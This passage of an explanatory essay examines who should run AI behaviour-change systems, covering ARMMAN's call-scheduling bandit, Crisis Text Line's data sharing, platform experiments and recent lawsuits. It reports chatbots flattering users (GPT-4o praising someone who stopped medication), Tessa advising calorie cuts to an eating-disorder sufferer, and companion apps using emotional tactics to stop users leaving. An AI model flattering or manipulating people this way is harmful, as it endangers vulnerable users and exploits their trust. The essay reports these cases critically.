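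## Should nonprofits run them?

Nonprofits can be good operators for people whom no insurer, employer or company has a financial reason to help. They rarely profit from heavier use of a service, and they have few ways to punish anyone who ignores a message. But users neither pay for the service nor vote on who runs it. Donors fund it and may judge it by how many people it reaches, and the companies that supply much of the technology can later change or withdraw it.

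### Whom should the health workers call?

ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit for maternal and child health, runs mMitra, a free phone service that sends pregnant women and new mothers a recorded message every week until the baby is a year old. Each message lasts a minute or two, is in the woman's preferred language, and suits the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. About 90% of users live below the World Bank's international poverty line (Verma, Dasgupta et al., *Decisions and Deployment*, 2026), so few businesses would expect to earn anything from them.

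About 22% of the women drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can bring a woman back, but ARMMAN has far too few workers to call everyone. In 2020 it began working with Google researchers on software that would choose whom to call.

The software uses a restless bandit, which treats each woman as a small model with two states. She is engaged in any week when she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and disengaged otherwise. She may switch states from one week to the next, and a call changes the odds. ("Restless" means that people can change state even when nobody calls them.)

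Suppose Asha and Meena both stopped listening this week. Asha often misses a week and comes back, so she has a 50% chance of listening next week without a call and a 95% chance with one. Meena rarely comes back on her own, and her chances are 5% and 45%. Software that optimized only for next week would call Asha, because a call raises her chance by 45 points and Meena's by 40.

Looking further ahead reverses the choice. Let *b* be the chance that a woman comes back without a call, *c* the chance that she comes back with one, and *a* the chance that a woman who is listening keeps listening the next week. A single call then adds, on average:

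extra weeks of listening = (*c* − *b*) / (1 − *a* + *b*)

If *a* is 90% for both women, calling Asha adds 0.75 weeks and calling Meena adds about 2.7, because Meena would otherwise stay away for months. ARMMAN's software uses a more general score, the Whittle index, which also takes future calls into account. A woman's index is the imaginary bonus for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally worthwhile. Each week, the health workers call the women with the highest scores.

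No woman stays in the program long enough for the software to estimate her odds from her record alone. For *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), Mate, Madaan and colleagues sorted 4,238 past users into 40 clusters with similar listening patterns, then assigned each new user to a cluster based on details such as age, education and income. Clustering also let them calculate every possible score in advance, which matters to a nonprofit with little computing power.

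### What the calls achieved

Mate and colleagues tested the method in spring 2021 on 23,003 women and randomly divided them into three groups of about 7,668. Each week for seven weeks, they counted how many fewer women were engaged than at the start, then added up the seven counts.

| Group | Calls by health workers | Weeks of listening lost | Change from no extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra calls | None | 1,944 | |
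| Calls in order of enrollment | About 225 a week | 1,843 | −5% |
| Calls chosen by the software | About 225 a week | 1,322 | −32% |

Calling women in order of enrollment had no detectable effect, so the benefit seems to depend on choosing the right people. The difference between the software's group and the group with no extra calls was statistically significant (p = 0.044), but the evidence that the software did better than enrollment order was weaker (p = 0.098). About 1,575 calls saved 622 weeks of listening during the study, or about 0.4 weeks per call.

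A later trial with 9,000 women tested a new version, which the researchers trained to produce good call lists rather than accurate predictions about each woman. Verma and colleagues report that it reduced the losses by 31%. The older version reduced them by only 10% in this trial, even though health workers called a larger share of the women each week, so its 32% reduction in the first trial may have been partly luck.

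Maximizing total listening disadvantages some women. In the first week of the 2021 trial, the software picked women from only four of the 40 clusters, all with a good chance of responding. A woman who is very unlikely to respond gets a low score even if she needs the advice most. Researchers can check whether the system neglects disadvantaged groups, but only with the data they have. ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion, so *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) used education and income for its fairness tests.

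### Did the mothers' health habits change?

*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) acknowledged that ARMMAN had always judged the software by a proxy, how much women listened, and that no one had shown that its calls changed their behavior.

Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in *Beyond Listenership*. They randomly divided 34,453 registered women into two groups, and software chose 4,495 women from each in the same way. Health workers tried to call the chosen women in the first group, but nobody called those in the second. Interviewers who did not know which group a woman belonged to later surveyed 701 mothers from the first group and 850 from the second.

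Among women who enrolled in the first two of the study's three months, 30.6% of those called were still taking calcium pills after giving birth, compared with 24.4% of those not called. For iron pills, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4%, a difference that chance could more easily explain (p = 0.098). Among women who enrolled in the third month, there was no significant difference between the two groups. The researchers suggest that these women were already listening more, which left less room for improvement.

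Most of the survey's 23 questions showed no clear difference between the two groups. Even if the calls did nothing, about one question would pass the usual significance test by chance. Two passed, one about calcium and one about the baby's weight at birth. The researchers present the birth-weight question as a test of knowledge, but 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight. The answers scored as correct were "2.5" and "more than 2.5," presumably kilograms, so the question seems to measure whether the baby was heavy enough. Healthier babies would be a more important result than better-informed mothers, but one survey question is weak evidence that the calls improved babies' health.

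Selection bias may also have made the program look more effective than it was. The researchers surveyed only the women in the first group who had answered the health worker's call, about 77% of those selected, but could not exclude women in the comparison group who would have ignored such a call. Women who answer a health worker's call may also be more likely to take their pills. Everyone in the final comparison had answered the survey call, which reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. The preliminary study, which kept everyone the software had selected, found no conclusive effect.

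ARMMAN's calls probably keep some women listening, and they may lead a few more to take supplements. Most operators have shown less than that, since many never check whether their proxy leads to the change they want.

### What donors count

ARMMAN's *Impact Report Q4 FY 2024* (2025) begins with the number of women and children its programs have reached, 63 million. Donors also set targets by the number of people reached. *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the foundation and MTN, a telecom company, plan to spend $25 million to reach 500,000 women in Nigeria by 2030, or $50 per woman. The purpose is to prevent maternal deaths, but the target is the number of women reached.

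Reach is easy to count, while proving that a program prevented deaths takes years and a very large trial. But judging programs by reach can lead a nonprofit to choose the worse one. Suppose $1 million pays for recorded messages to a million women, 300,000 of whom are still listening a year later. The same money could instead pay for messages to 600,000 women and calls to those who stop listening, leaving 360,000 listening after a year. The second program keeps 60,000 more women listening, but the first looks much better in a report to the donor because it reached 400,000 more.

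Donated technology brings another kind of dependence. According to ARMMAN (2021), Google Research and Google.org, the company's charitable arm, helped pay for ARMMAN's project. IndiaMedToday (2021) reported a further $530,000 from Google.org. In 2025, ARMMAN joined 20 organizations that share $30 million, cloud credits and six months of help from Google employees, according to Google's *Leading the change*. ARMMAN could hardly have afforded such expertise. In return, Google's researchers test their methods on a real problem. In a funding application on MIT Solve, ARMMAN described mMitra as a future "sandbox for testing innovations."

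Google employees also helped evaluate the software they had helped build. They published the disappointing results along with the good ones, but donors should still pay for an evaluation by people with no stake in the outcome.

### Crisis Text Line and its for-profit company

Pressure to find money led the nonprofit Crisis Text Line into a conflict of interest. Americans in distress can text it for free, and a trained volunteer writes back. When too many people text at once, software ranks who gets help first.

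danah boyd, a technology scholar and founding board member, explains the decision in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). Foundations kept urging the nonprofit to find other income. It could have billed insurers, but boyd thought that what they really wanted was data. The board refused to sell data outright. It did let the founder start a for-profit company, Loris.ai, and gave the company controlled access to conversations without identifying details. Loris used them to develop software for customer service agents, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. An announcement that Truth or Fiction quotes said that Crisis Text Line was the majority owner of Loris and had the same founder and chief executive.

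The nonprofit's website had promised in 2016 that it would "never ever ever" allow commercial use of the data. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, and the nonprofit ended it within days. The nonprofit stressed in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that the data had been anonymous and secure. EPIC (2022), a privacy group, replied that no technique for removing names could justify making money from conversations with people in crisis.

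The main failure was in who made the decision. The board had to judge whether sharing the data was fair to texters, but the nonprofit stood to gain if Loris did well, and its chief executive also ran Loris. No one represented the texters in the decision. They had consented only by accepting terms of service, which boyd knew nobody in crisis would read.

Outside approval did not help because it covered only part of what the nonprofit was doing. EPIC had praised its data practices in 2018 after a discussion that covered academic research but not Loris. The board had a chance to correct the mistake in 2020, when boyd became its chair and ordered audits of the nonprofit's data use. But boyd chose to address serious staff complaints about the organization before reviewing the Loris contract.

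In *Response From Crisis Text Line* (2025), the current chief executive, Dena Trujillo, says that Loris used no data after early 2020 and that the nonprofit never made money from the arrangement. An ethics board has overseen the nonprofit's in-house research since 2023. A data trust would give independent trustees control of the records, so an organization that needs money would have less say over how they are used.

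### A chatbot that changed after its trial

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) lost control of Tessa, a chatbot it had paid researchers to develop to help prevent eating disorders. The version the researchers tested could give only prewritten answers, because they thought generative AI was not ready for these users. A company called Cass then ran Tessa as a free service.

In 2022, Cass, the company that ran the National Eating Disorders Association's (NEDA) chatbot Tessa, added a feature that let Tessa compose new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that, according to Cass, NEDA's contract allowed the change. NEDA says that nobody told it and that it would have refused. Either way, NEDA was unknowingly offering the public a different system from the one researchers had tested.

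NEDA had some warning of problems with its chatbot, Tessa. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders group sent it screenshots in which Tessa urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Cass removed that text, which it said was prewritten, and early in 2023 it corrected a generated answer after another complaint. Neither incident led NEDA to test the chatbot thoroughly.

In March 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) told volunteers that it was closing its helpline after more than 20 years and moving toward automated help from a chatbot, Tessa. It also fired four helpline employees who had formed a union, according to The Guardian's *US eating disorder helpline takes down AI chatbot over harmful advice* (2023). NEDA later said its decisions about the helpline and the chatbot were separate. In May, Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder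 since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It told her to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned.

*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* recounts that NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's complaint, then deleted its statement. It took Tessa down less than a day after she sent screenshots. For months before that, it had relied on complaints to learn what its chatbot was telling people. NEDA could have required Cass to get written approval for every change, and had a clinician test Tessa after each change with fifty questions about weight and food. A nonprofit that pays nothing for software may find it hard to demand such terms, but it can refuse to offer the software without them.

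The closure also shows that a nonprofit can have power over people even when it cannot fine them or cut their pay. Someone who depended on the helpline could not keep it by refusing to use the chatbot.

### Letting local staff choose

An HIV-prevention project gave AI a smaller role. *Living health-promotion campaigns for communities in the United States* (Chan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes software that searched social media for HIV posts that suggested something practical to do, such as where to find free condoms. Only 607 of the 13,314 posts in the training data did this. A researcher then removed unsuitable posts from the software's selection. In an online test, 260 men who have sex with men rated the software's choices above randomly chosen HIV posts, and rated the choices that a person had checked highest.

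The researchers then worked with 11 public health departments and eight community organizations, which together covered 42 American counties. For eight weeks, each received about 30 suggested posts a day. The software chose roughly half of them and the rest were random HIV posts, but the staff did not know which were which. They shared the software's choices 273 times and the random ones 39 times.

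In the study, the software found messages that local staff wanted to use, but its choices drew no more likes, replies and shares per post than randomly chosen messages. The researchers did not measure whether anyone got tested for HIV or used a condom.

Even free suggestions require someone with time to read them. The 19 agencies shared 312 posts, but they would have shared 760 if each had met the minimum of five a week that the researchers requested. Two agencies dropped out because of staffing problems. The project also depended on the social media company X, and the software's data sources will have to change because of X's new terms for data access.

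Still, a bad suggestion could do little harm unless an employee decided to post it. Tessa's answers went straight to the user.

### Paying for upkeep

Grants often pay for building a system and run out while people are still using it. ARMMAN's five-year project with Google ended in summer 2025, after the software had served more than 350,000 mothers. Google's *Making every call count* reports that ARMMAN has published its models for others to use. This makes ARMMAN less dependent on one partner, but someone still has to retrain the models as users change and fix whatever breaks.

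Jacaranda Health, a nonprofit that sends health advice to mothers in four African countries by text message, treats monitoring as part of the service. *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) describes how Jacaranda continuously tracks the shares of women who consent, messages that arrive and questions its helpdesk resolves. Jacaranda found problems in Ghana through this tracking. These figures can show that a service is running but not that its advice is good, so Jacaranda has also used randomized trials.

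A nonprofit can also seek steadier support from a government. ARMMAN's *Q4 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026) describes mMitra's work with the city of Pune in five public hospitals. It also describes how Kilkari, a similar but much larger phone service, is becoming a bigger part of government health systems. ARMMAN is exploring the use of AI in Kilkari as well. Public money could keep the calls going after a donor leaves, but the agreement should specify whether officials may see which mothers stopped listening.

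## Should technology platforms and AI companies run them?

Technology companies have better tools for changing behavior than any other operator, but many of them earn more the longer people look at a screen. A company that sells advertising is a poor choice to run a system meant to get people off its own product. An AI company that charges for its assistant has less reason to maximize the time people spend using it. But it still needs users to come back, and outsiders can see little of what it does to bring them back.

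### Daily contact, rich data and fast experiments

Large technology platforms can reach far more people than ARMMAN, whose health workers could phone only about 225 women a week. A platform reaches its users many times a day and has records of when they wake, whom they talk to and what makes them stop scrolling. It can show a new design to a million people in the morning and have the first results that evening.

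Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, describe an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. Twitter ranked posts by the chance that a given user would like them, share them or reply:

score = P(user engages with the post | user sees the post)

Like Meta with its chatbots, Twitter used engagement as a proxy for benefit to the user. For two weeks, Twitter raised the scores of posts by randomly chosen users, which brought those users more likes, shares and replies. Each additional response led the average user to spend about 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the following two weeks. For the most responsive 1% of users, the increase was more than two minutes, roughly 19 times the median.

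Mummalaneni and colleagues conclude that a platform can raise total use by finding these people and steering more responses toward them. A health agency could use the same method to find the people a walking reminder helps most. But a platform funded by advertising has a stronger reason to look for the people who stay online longest when they get attention.

Suppose a platform shows one advertisement a minute and earns a cent for each. If a user goes to bed half an hour earlier instead of using the platform, it loses 30 cents a night, or about $110 a year. A sleep coach that had this effect on ten million people would cost the company $1.1 billion a year in revenue, while the benefit would go to the sleepers, their employers and their insurers.

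Subscriptions weaken this conflict. A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every reply, so longer conversations cost it money. But people cancel subscriptions they rarely use, which gives the company a reason to make its assistant a daily habit.

### Facebook's experiments on voting and emotion

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American adults a reminder to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 people, chosen at random, got the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 got nothing. Robert Bond, James Fowler and their colleagues then matched some of these users to public voting records. People who saw the reminder with pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw nothing, while the reminder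 without pictures had no detectable effect. The researchers estimated that the Facebook message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and that another 280,000 voted because a friend had seen it.

*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that a replication in the 2012 presidential election again found a significant increase in voting, although such reminders usually have less effect when a big campaign is already urging everyone to vote.

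The main objection to Facebook's voting reminders is that the company enrolled millions of people in an experiment on an election without asking them, and that it could have chosen whom to remind. Few people object to the reminders themselves. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain warned in 2014 that a platform could remind only one side's supporters, as a governing party could with a health coach. This could change the result of a close election, such as the one in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. In small elections, a reminder may also be how people learn that there is an election. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* reports that, among 267 people who saw reminders on a simulated version of Facebook, the number who had heard of a coming special election rose from 55 to 131. Among another 267 who saw no reminders, it rose from 44 to 50.

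The other experiment caused far more anger. For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed 689,003 users fewer of their friends' emotional posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts shifted the other way. These effects are tiny, and a change in word choice is weak evidence of a change in mood.

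When the researchers published the results in 2014, they argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy, which did not mention research until four months after the experiment. The journal later published an expression of concern about the lack of informed consent, while noting that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on human research. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, objected that such experiments manipulate what people see on a massive scale, with unknown consequences for them. They studied the same question by observing Twitter users without intervening, which gives weaker evidence of cause and effect.

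The objection holds even if the average effect was small. If one user in 10,000 was badly depressed that week, the study included about 70 such people, and Facebook had no plan for finding them.

### TikTok's time limit

In 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, which was supposed to reduce their use of the app. After reaching the limit, they had to enter a passcode to continue. State investigators later obtained internal documents about the limit, and parts of them became public in October 2024 through Kentucky's lawsuit.

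According to the complaint, the prompts reduced teenagers' average time on the app from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, which was still 47 minutes over the limit. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that TikTok had three measures of success for the tool, none of which was reduced time on the app. One was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage," according to the documents quoted in OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024).

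Kentucky also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes. Companies often set such thresholds before a test to catch unwanted side effects, but the alleged threshold applied to reduced use, which was the tool's stated purpose.

These are a plaintiff's allegations, and TikTok replied that the complaint took outdated documents out of context. The experiment's result is still informative. A passcode that teenagers could enter themselves was a very weak obstacle, and a company as skilled as TikTok at holding attention could surely have designed a stronger one.

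### Flattering answers and difficult goodbyes

Chatbots trained on user feedback can learn to please users in ways that harm them. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise, including one in which the chatbot congratulated a person who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within about three days.

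In two public explanations, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The chatbot's memory of past conversations may have made the problem worse in some cases. Before its release, the update did well on standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

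When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model in August 2025, so many people protested that it restored the old one for paying subscribers within days. This weakens the argument that users will reject a chatbot that is bad for them.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, sometimes make it hard to end a conversation. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues examined popular companion apps' replies to 1,200 goodbyes and found that 37% used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. Some replies expressed hurt that the user was going so soon, and others offered a secret or a photograph. The researchers found no such replies from Flourish, an app intended to improve wellbeing, so a company can build a companion app that doesn't use these tactics.

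They then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones produced up to 14 times as many messages after the goodbye as an ordinary farewell did. Participants stayed out of curiosity or to argue, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Participants also saw the tactics as manipulative and were more inclined to give up an app that used them. A company would keep the tactics if it counted messages over the next ten minutes, but might drop them if it counted subscribers a year later.

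### Health assistants and their data

By early 2026, several of the largest technology companies had moved into health advice. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Health, and Google was offering Fitbit subscribers a coach built on its Gemini models. Anthropic let American subscribers connect their health records to Claude, and Amazon gave patients of One Medical, its chain of clinics, an assistant that could also book appointments and renew prescriptions.

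Amazon and Google have different incentives. Amazon sells medicines and doctor's visits, so it may profit when its assistant recommends one. Google earns most of its money from advertising, though the Fitbit coach is part of a paid plan. To win European approval for buying Fitbit, Google promised in 2020 that for ten years it would not use Europeans' Fitbit health data for advertising. Regulators can enforce that promise, so it is a stronger protection than a statement in a privacy policy, but the habits people form with a coach may last much longer than ten years.

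OpenAI keeps health conversations apart from other chats and said when it launched this feature that it would not use them to train its main models. A few weeks later it began testing ads in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT. It said advertisers would not see conversations or influence answers, and that it would not show ads near sensitive subjects such as health. That boundary is hard to draw, because someone who asks for quick dinners after learning she is diabetic is asking about both recipes and health. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising.

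HIPAA, the American health privacy law, generally covers doctors, insurers and their contractors, but usually not technology companies to which people upload their own records. Courts can also override a company's privacy promises. In 2025, a judge hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for months.

### The companies' own rules

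AI companies publish documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should not flatter users and should support users' ties with other people, so that users don't come to rely emotionally on the chatbot. Anthropic's constitution for Claude rejects engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

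As written, these rules are closer to the standard of users' own interests than anything an insurer or employer has published about its wellness program, but it is hard to find out whether the companies follow them.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its newest model behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. The improvement may well be real, but OpenAI wrote the test, chose the conversations and used software to grade the answers. The previous version, which failed half the test, was already in public use. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of about 800 million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

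Rules for a model also don't bind the managers who set business targets. OpenAI has said it does not optimize ChatGPT for time spent and cares more about whether people did what they came to do. In the same statement, it said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that an internal memo had set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal without optimizing for time spent, but daily use is also a measure of engagement.

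Other companies' private rules have been worse than their public image. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an internal Meta standards document allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

Meta's record with its older products is another reason to want outside checks. At a trial in August 2026, state lawyers showed a designer a 2023 slide deck he had helped write about responding to regulation. One line, which he did not remember writing, read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine" (Daily Journal, *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use*, 2026). A month later, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, including about data privacy (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*).

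### Addictive design in court

In 2026, American courts began to treat a platform's design as a possible cause of harm, separate from what people post on it. The first case to reach a jury in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman, known as KGM or Kaley, who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplaying videos, and notifications. The judge told jurors to ignore the content she had seen, because Section 230 of a 1996 federal law shields companies from liability for what their users post.

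On March 25, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $3 million in damages, recommended another $3 million as punishment, and assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). The plaintiff had to show only that the platforms were a substantial factor in her harm. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Two of the twelve jurors consistently sided with the companies. The verdict concerns one person, so it does not establish how often these designs make teenagers ill.

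The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Their lawyers had argued throughout the trial that the case intruded on Section 230. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) similarly argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabeled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. The objection has some force, since a feed with nothing worth watching would not hook anyone. It is weaker against a 2 a.m. notification, which interrupts sleep whatever it contains.

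The largest case ended in a settlement. On August 26, eight days into a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay nearly all the states up to $17.1 billion over ten years, and a federal judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The full amount averages about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) puts at $201 billion.

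The product changes may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the limit covers Instagram and Facebook combined, and users must pause after 15 minutes of continuous use. Unlike TikTok's passcode, Meta's limit does not leave the decision to the teenager at the moment of temptation.

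If rival platforms accept similar terms, Meta's limit will fall to one hour, the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and Meta will owe about $5 billion of the total that it would otherwise keep. This condition protects Meta's business, but it also addresses the risk that teenagers will simply move to a competitor if only one platform restrains itself.

The settlement leaves large gaps. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that it does not restrict infinite scroll. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may never learn whether the limits work. The time limit and night block initially last only five years,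 according to CyberInsider, while most other terms last ten. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) describes critics who doubt that such restrictions would have survived a constitutional challenge if a law or court had imposed them. Other states could therefore find it hard to legislate the same terms.

A second trial in Los Angeles, over features such as endless scrolling, reached jury selection in late October. Meta settled first, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap, the maker of Snapchat, followed on November 2. Lawsuits by other individuals and school districts continue. The settlements compensate some of the people who sued, but they keep evidence out of open court and delay an answer to the legal question.

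### Can users simply leave?

The best argument for platforms is that nobody has to use them. An employee cannot easily refuse her employer's program, and a citizen cannot simply switch to another government, but anyone can delete an app. People will also pay for products that help them, so a company that makes its users miserable should lose them to a better competitor. The argument is right about coercion, since a platform cannot raise a user's insurance premium or cut her benefits.

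It is less convincing about choice. Before the 2018 elections, Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid a random group of Americans to give up Facebook for four weeks. The participants became slightly happier, and weeks after the payments ended they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group. If they had been using Facebook as much as suited them best, four weeks away should not have changed their use so much.

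People may also stay on a platform because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if other students kept their accounts. But the students would have paid $28 on average to have everyone at their college leave, themselves included. A company that looked only at usage would conclude that the students valued the product.

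An AI coach doesn't depend on friends in this way, but it becomes harder to replace as it collects information about its user. After two years, Rosa's quit-smoking app might have data showing that Sunday evenings are hard for her, that her sister's jokes help and that statistics about cancer make her want to smoke. A competitor would have to collect this information again while she was trying not to relapse. Letting her download her conversations would help only if the new coach could use them.

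Paying customers push a company to improve its product when they can tell whether it works. A user can tell whether an app found her a recipe, but not whether it prevented a heart attack. Suppose an AI health coach lowers the risk of a heart attack over ten years from 4% to 3%. Among 1,000 users, ten avoid one, and none of the ten will ever know it. But all 1,000 can tell which coach is more pleasant to talk to, so competition will make coaches more pleasant faster than it makes them better at preventing heart attacks.

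People will also pay much less to limit their use of social media than platforms earn from their attention. In the study by Chopra and colleagues, heavy users of social media valued a year's access to an app blocker at about $3 before any persuasion. In 2023, Meta's revenue per Facebook user in the United States and Canada was more than $200.

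## Whose influence do people accept, and what makes it legitimate?

People tend to accept influence when they trust the motives behind it, but their acceptance does not make the influence legitimate. Surveys can measure acceptance, but they cannot establish legitimacy, which depends on whether an operator is entitled to try to change someone's behavior. For example, a user may like a sleep coach that secretly reports to her employer, while a parent may resent a vaccination reminder that an elected council had every right to send.

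### Approval in surveys

Most people approve of most nudges that researchers describe to them. *Do Europeans like nudges?* (Reisch and Sunstein, 2016) found majority support in six European countries. *Trusting nudges?* (Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser, 2019) surveyed about 5,500 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States on 15 policies, such as menu labels and a meat-free day in public canteens. It reports strong majority support in all five countries, highest in South Korea and lowest in Denmark.

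People who trusted public institutions, such as the courts and parliament, approved more often. For a policy to encourage green energy, predicted approval rose from about 55% at the lowest level of trust to almost 95% at the highest, with other characteristics held equal. Trust in other people made no clear difference, so the link seems specific to institutions. The survey cannot show that trust caused the approval.

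Approval was lower among the people a policy would affect most. Smokers were less supportive of anti-smoking campaigns, and people who often ate meat objected more to the meat-free day. High approval can therefore mean that a majority supports steering the behavior of a minority.

People also expect nudges to influence others more than themselves. In *The role of perceived effectiveness on the acceptability of choice architecture*, Bang, Shu and Weber (2018) asked 242 Americans about a form that made organ donation the default. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its likely effect at 3.2 on themselves and 5.1 on others. Across all the nudges in that study, people were happier about a change if they thought it would influence others, but its expected influence on themselves made no detectable difference. In a second study, expected influence on themselves and on others both made a difference.

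### The same nudge from different senders

In the second study, Bang and colleagues also asked 226 people how glad they would be if a particular institution or a friend made a change. The table shows the average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Change | Company | Government | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller plates | 4.24 (restaurant) | 4.25 | 4.78 |
| New wording for the fat content of beef | 4.09 (grocery store) | 3.50 | |
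| Organ donation as the default | 3.80 (insurer) | 4.18 | |
| Calling an airline's carbon fee an "offset" | 4.42 (airline) | 4.30 | |

Neither the government nor companies had a general advantage. Bang and colleagues conclude that motives matter more than who makes a change. Changes that people attributed to concern for the environment averaged 5.09, compared with 4.66 for health and 3.72 for money.

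The result for smaller plates fits this conclusion poorly. For the restaurant, 77% of answers gave cost or profit as the motive, while the most common answer for the government cafeteria was healthier eating. Yet people rated the two almost the same. People may also have credited a sender with good motives because they already liked the change.

Other comparisons have mixed results. *The acceptability of behavioural interventions in financial decision-making* reviews earlier studies, most of which found less support for governments than for companies or experts, and reports an experiment with 684 members of a Dutch regulator's consumer panel. Half read that policymakers would use seven techniques, and half read that financial companies would. Ratings differed for only one technique, the default, which members rated 3.32 out of 5 when companies would use it and 3.14 when policymakers would.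 The panel was 83% male or of unstated gender and averaged 62 years old, so it does not represent the Dutch public.

*Citizen approval of nudging interventions promoting healthy eating* surveyed 1,441 people in the United States and seven European countries and found more approval for experts than for policymakers. *What do Germans really think about health-nudges?* (Krisam, Maier and colleagues, 2021) asked 1,000 Germans about the government, public health insurers, private companies and independent experts, and found that all four were acceptable to them. But 78% had never heard of nudging, and the 90% whom the researchers count as supporters of the concept include 39% who were neutral.

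These studies asked about simple changes, such as moving healthy food to a better shelf. People who don't care who rearranged the supermarket may care a great deal about who reads their conversations with an AI coach.

### Whose politics?

*On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, 2017) tested whether people judge a technique by the cause it serves. The researchers described five nudges to 462 American adults and randomly paired each nudge with a liberal or conservative example. One was to tell people how others behave. Some participants read that it could get more low-income people to claim food aid, and others read that it could get more high-income people to claim tax breaks. The researchers then asked everyone to set the examples aside and judge each technique in general.

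Very liberal people rated the techniques 0.62 standard deviations higher when the examples were liberal than when they were conservative, and very conservative people rated them 0.26 standard deviations higher when the examples were conservative. In a second experiment, 355 adults read about automatic enrollment in retirement savings. The Bush and Obama administrations had both enforced the law behind it. Liberals liked the policy better when they read that the Obama administration had enforced the law, and conservatives liked it better when they read that the Bush administration had.

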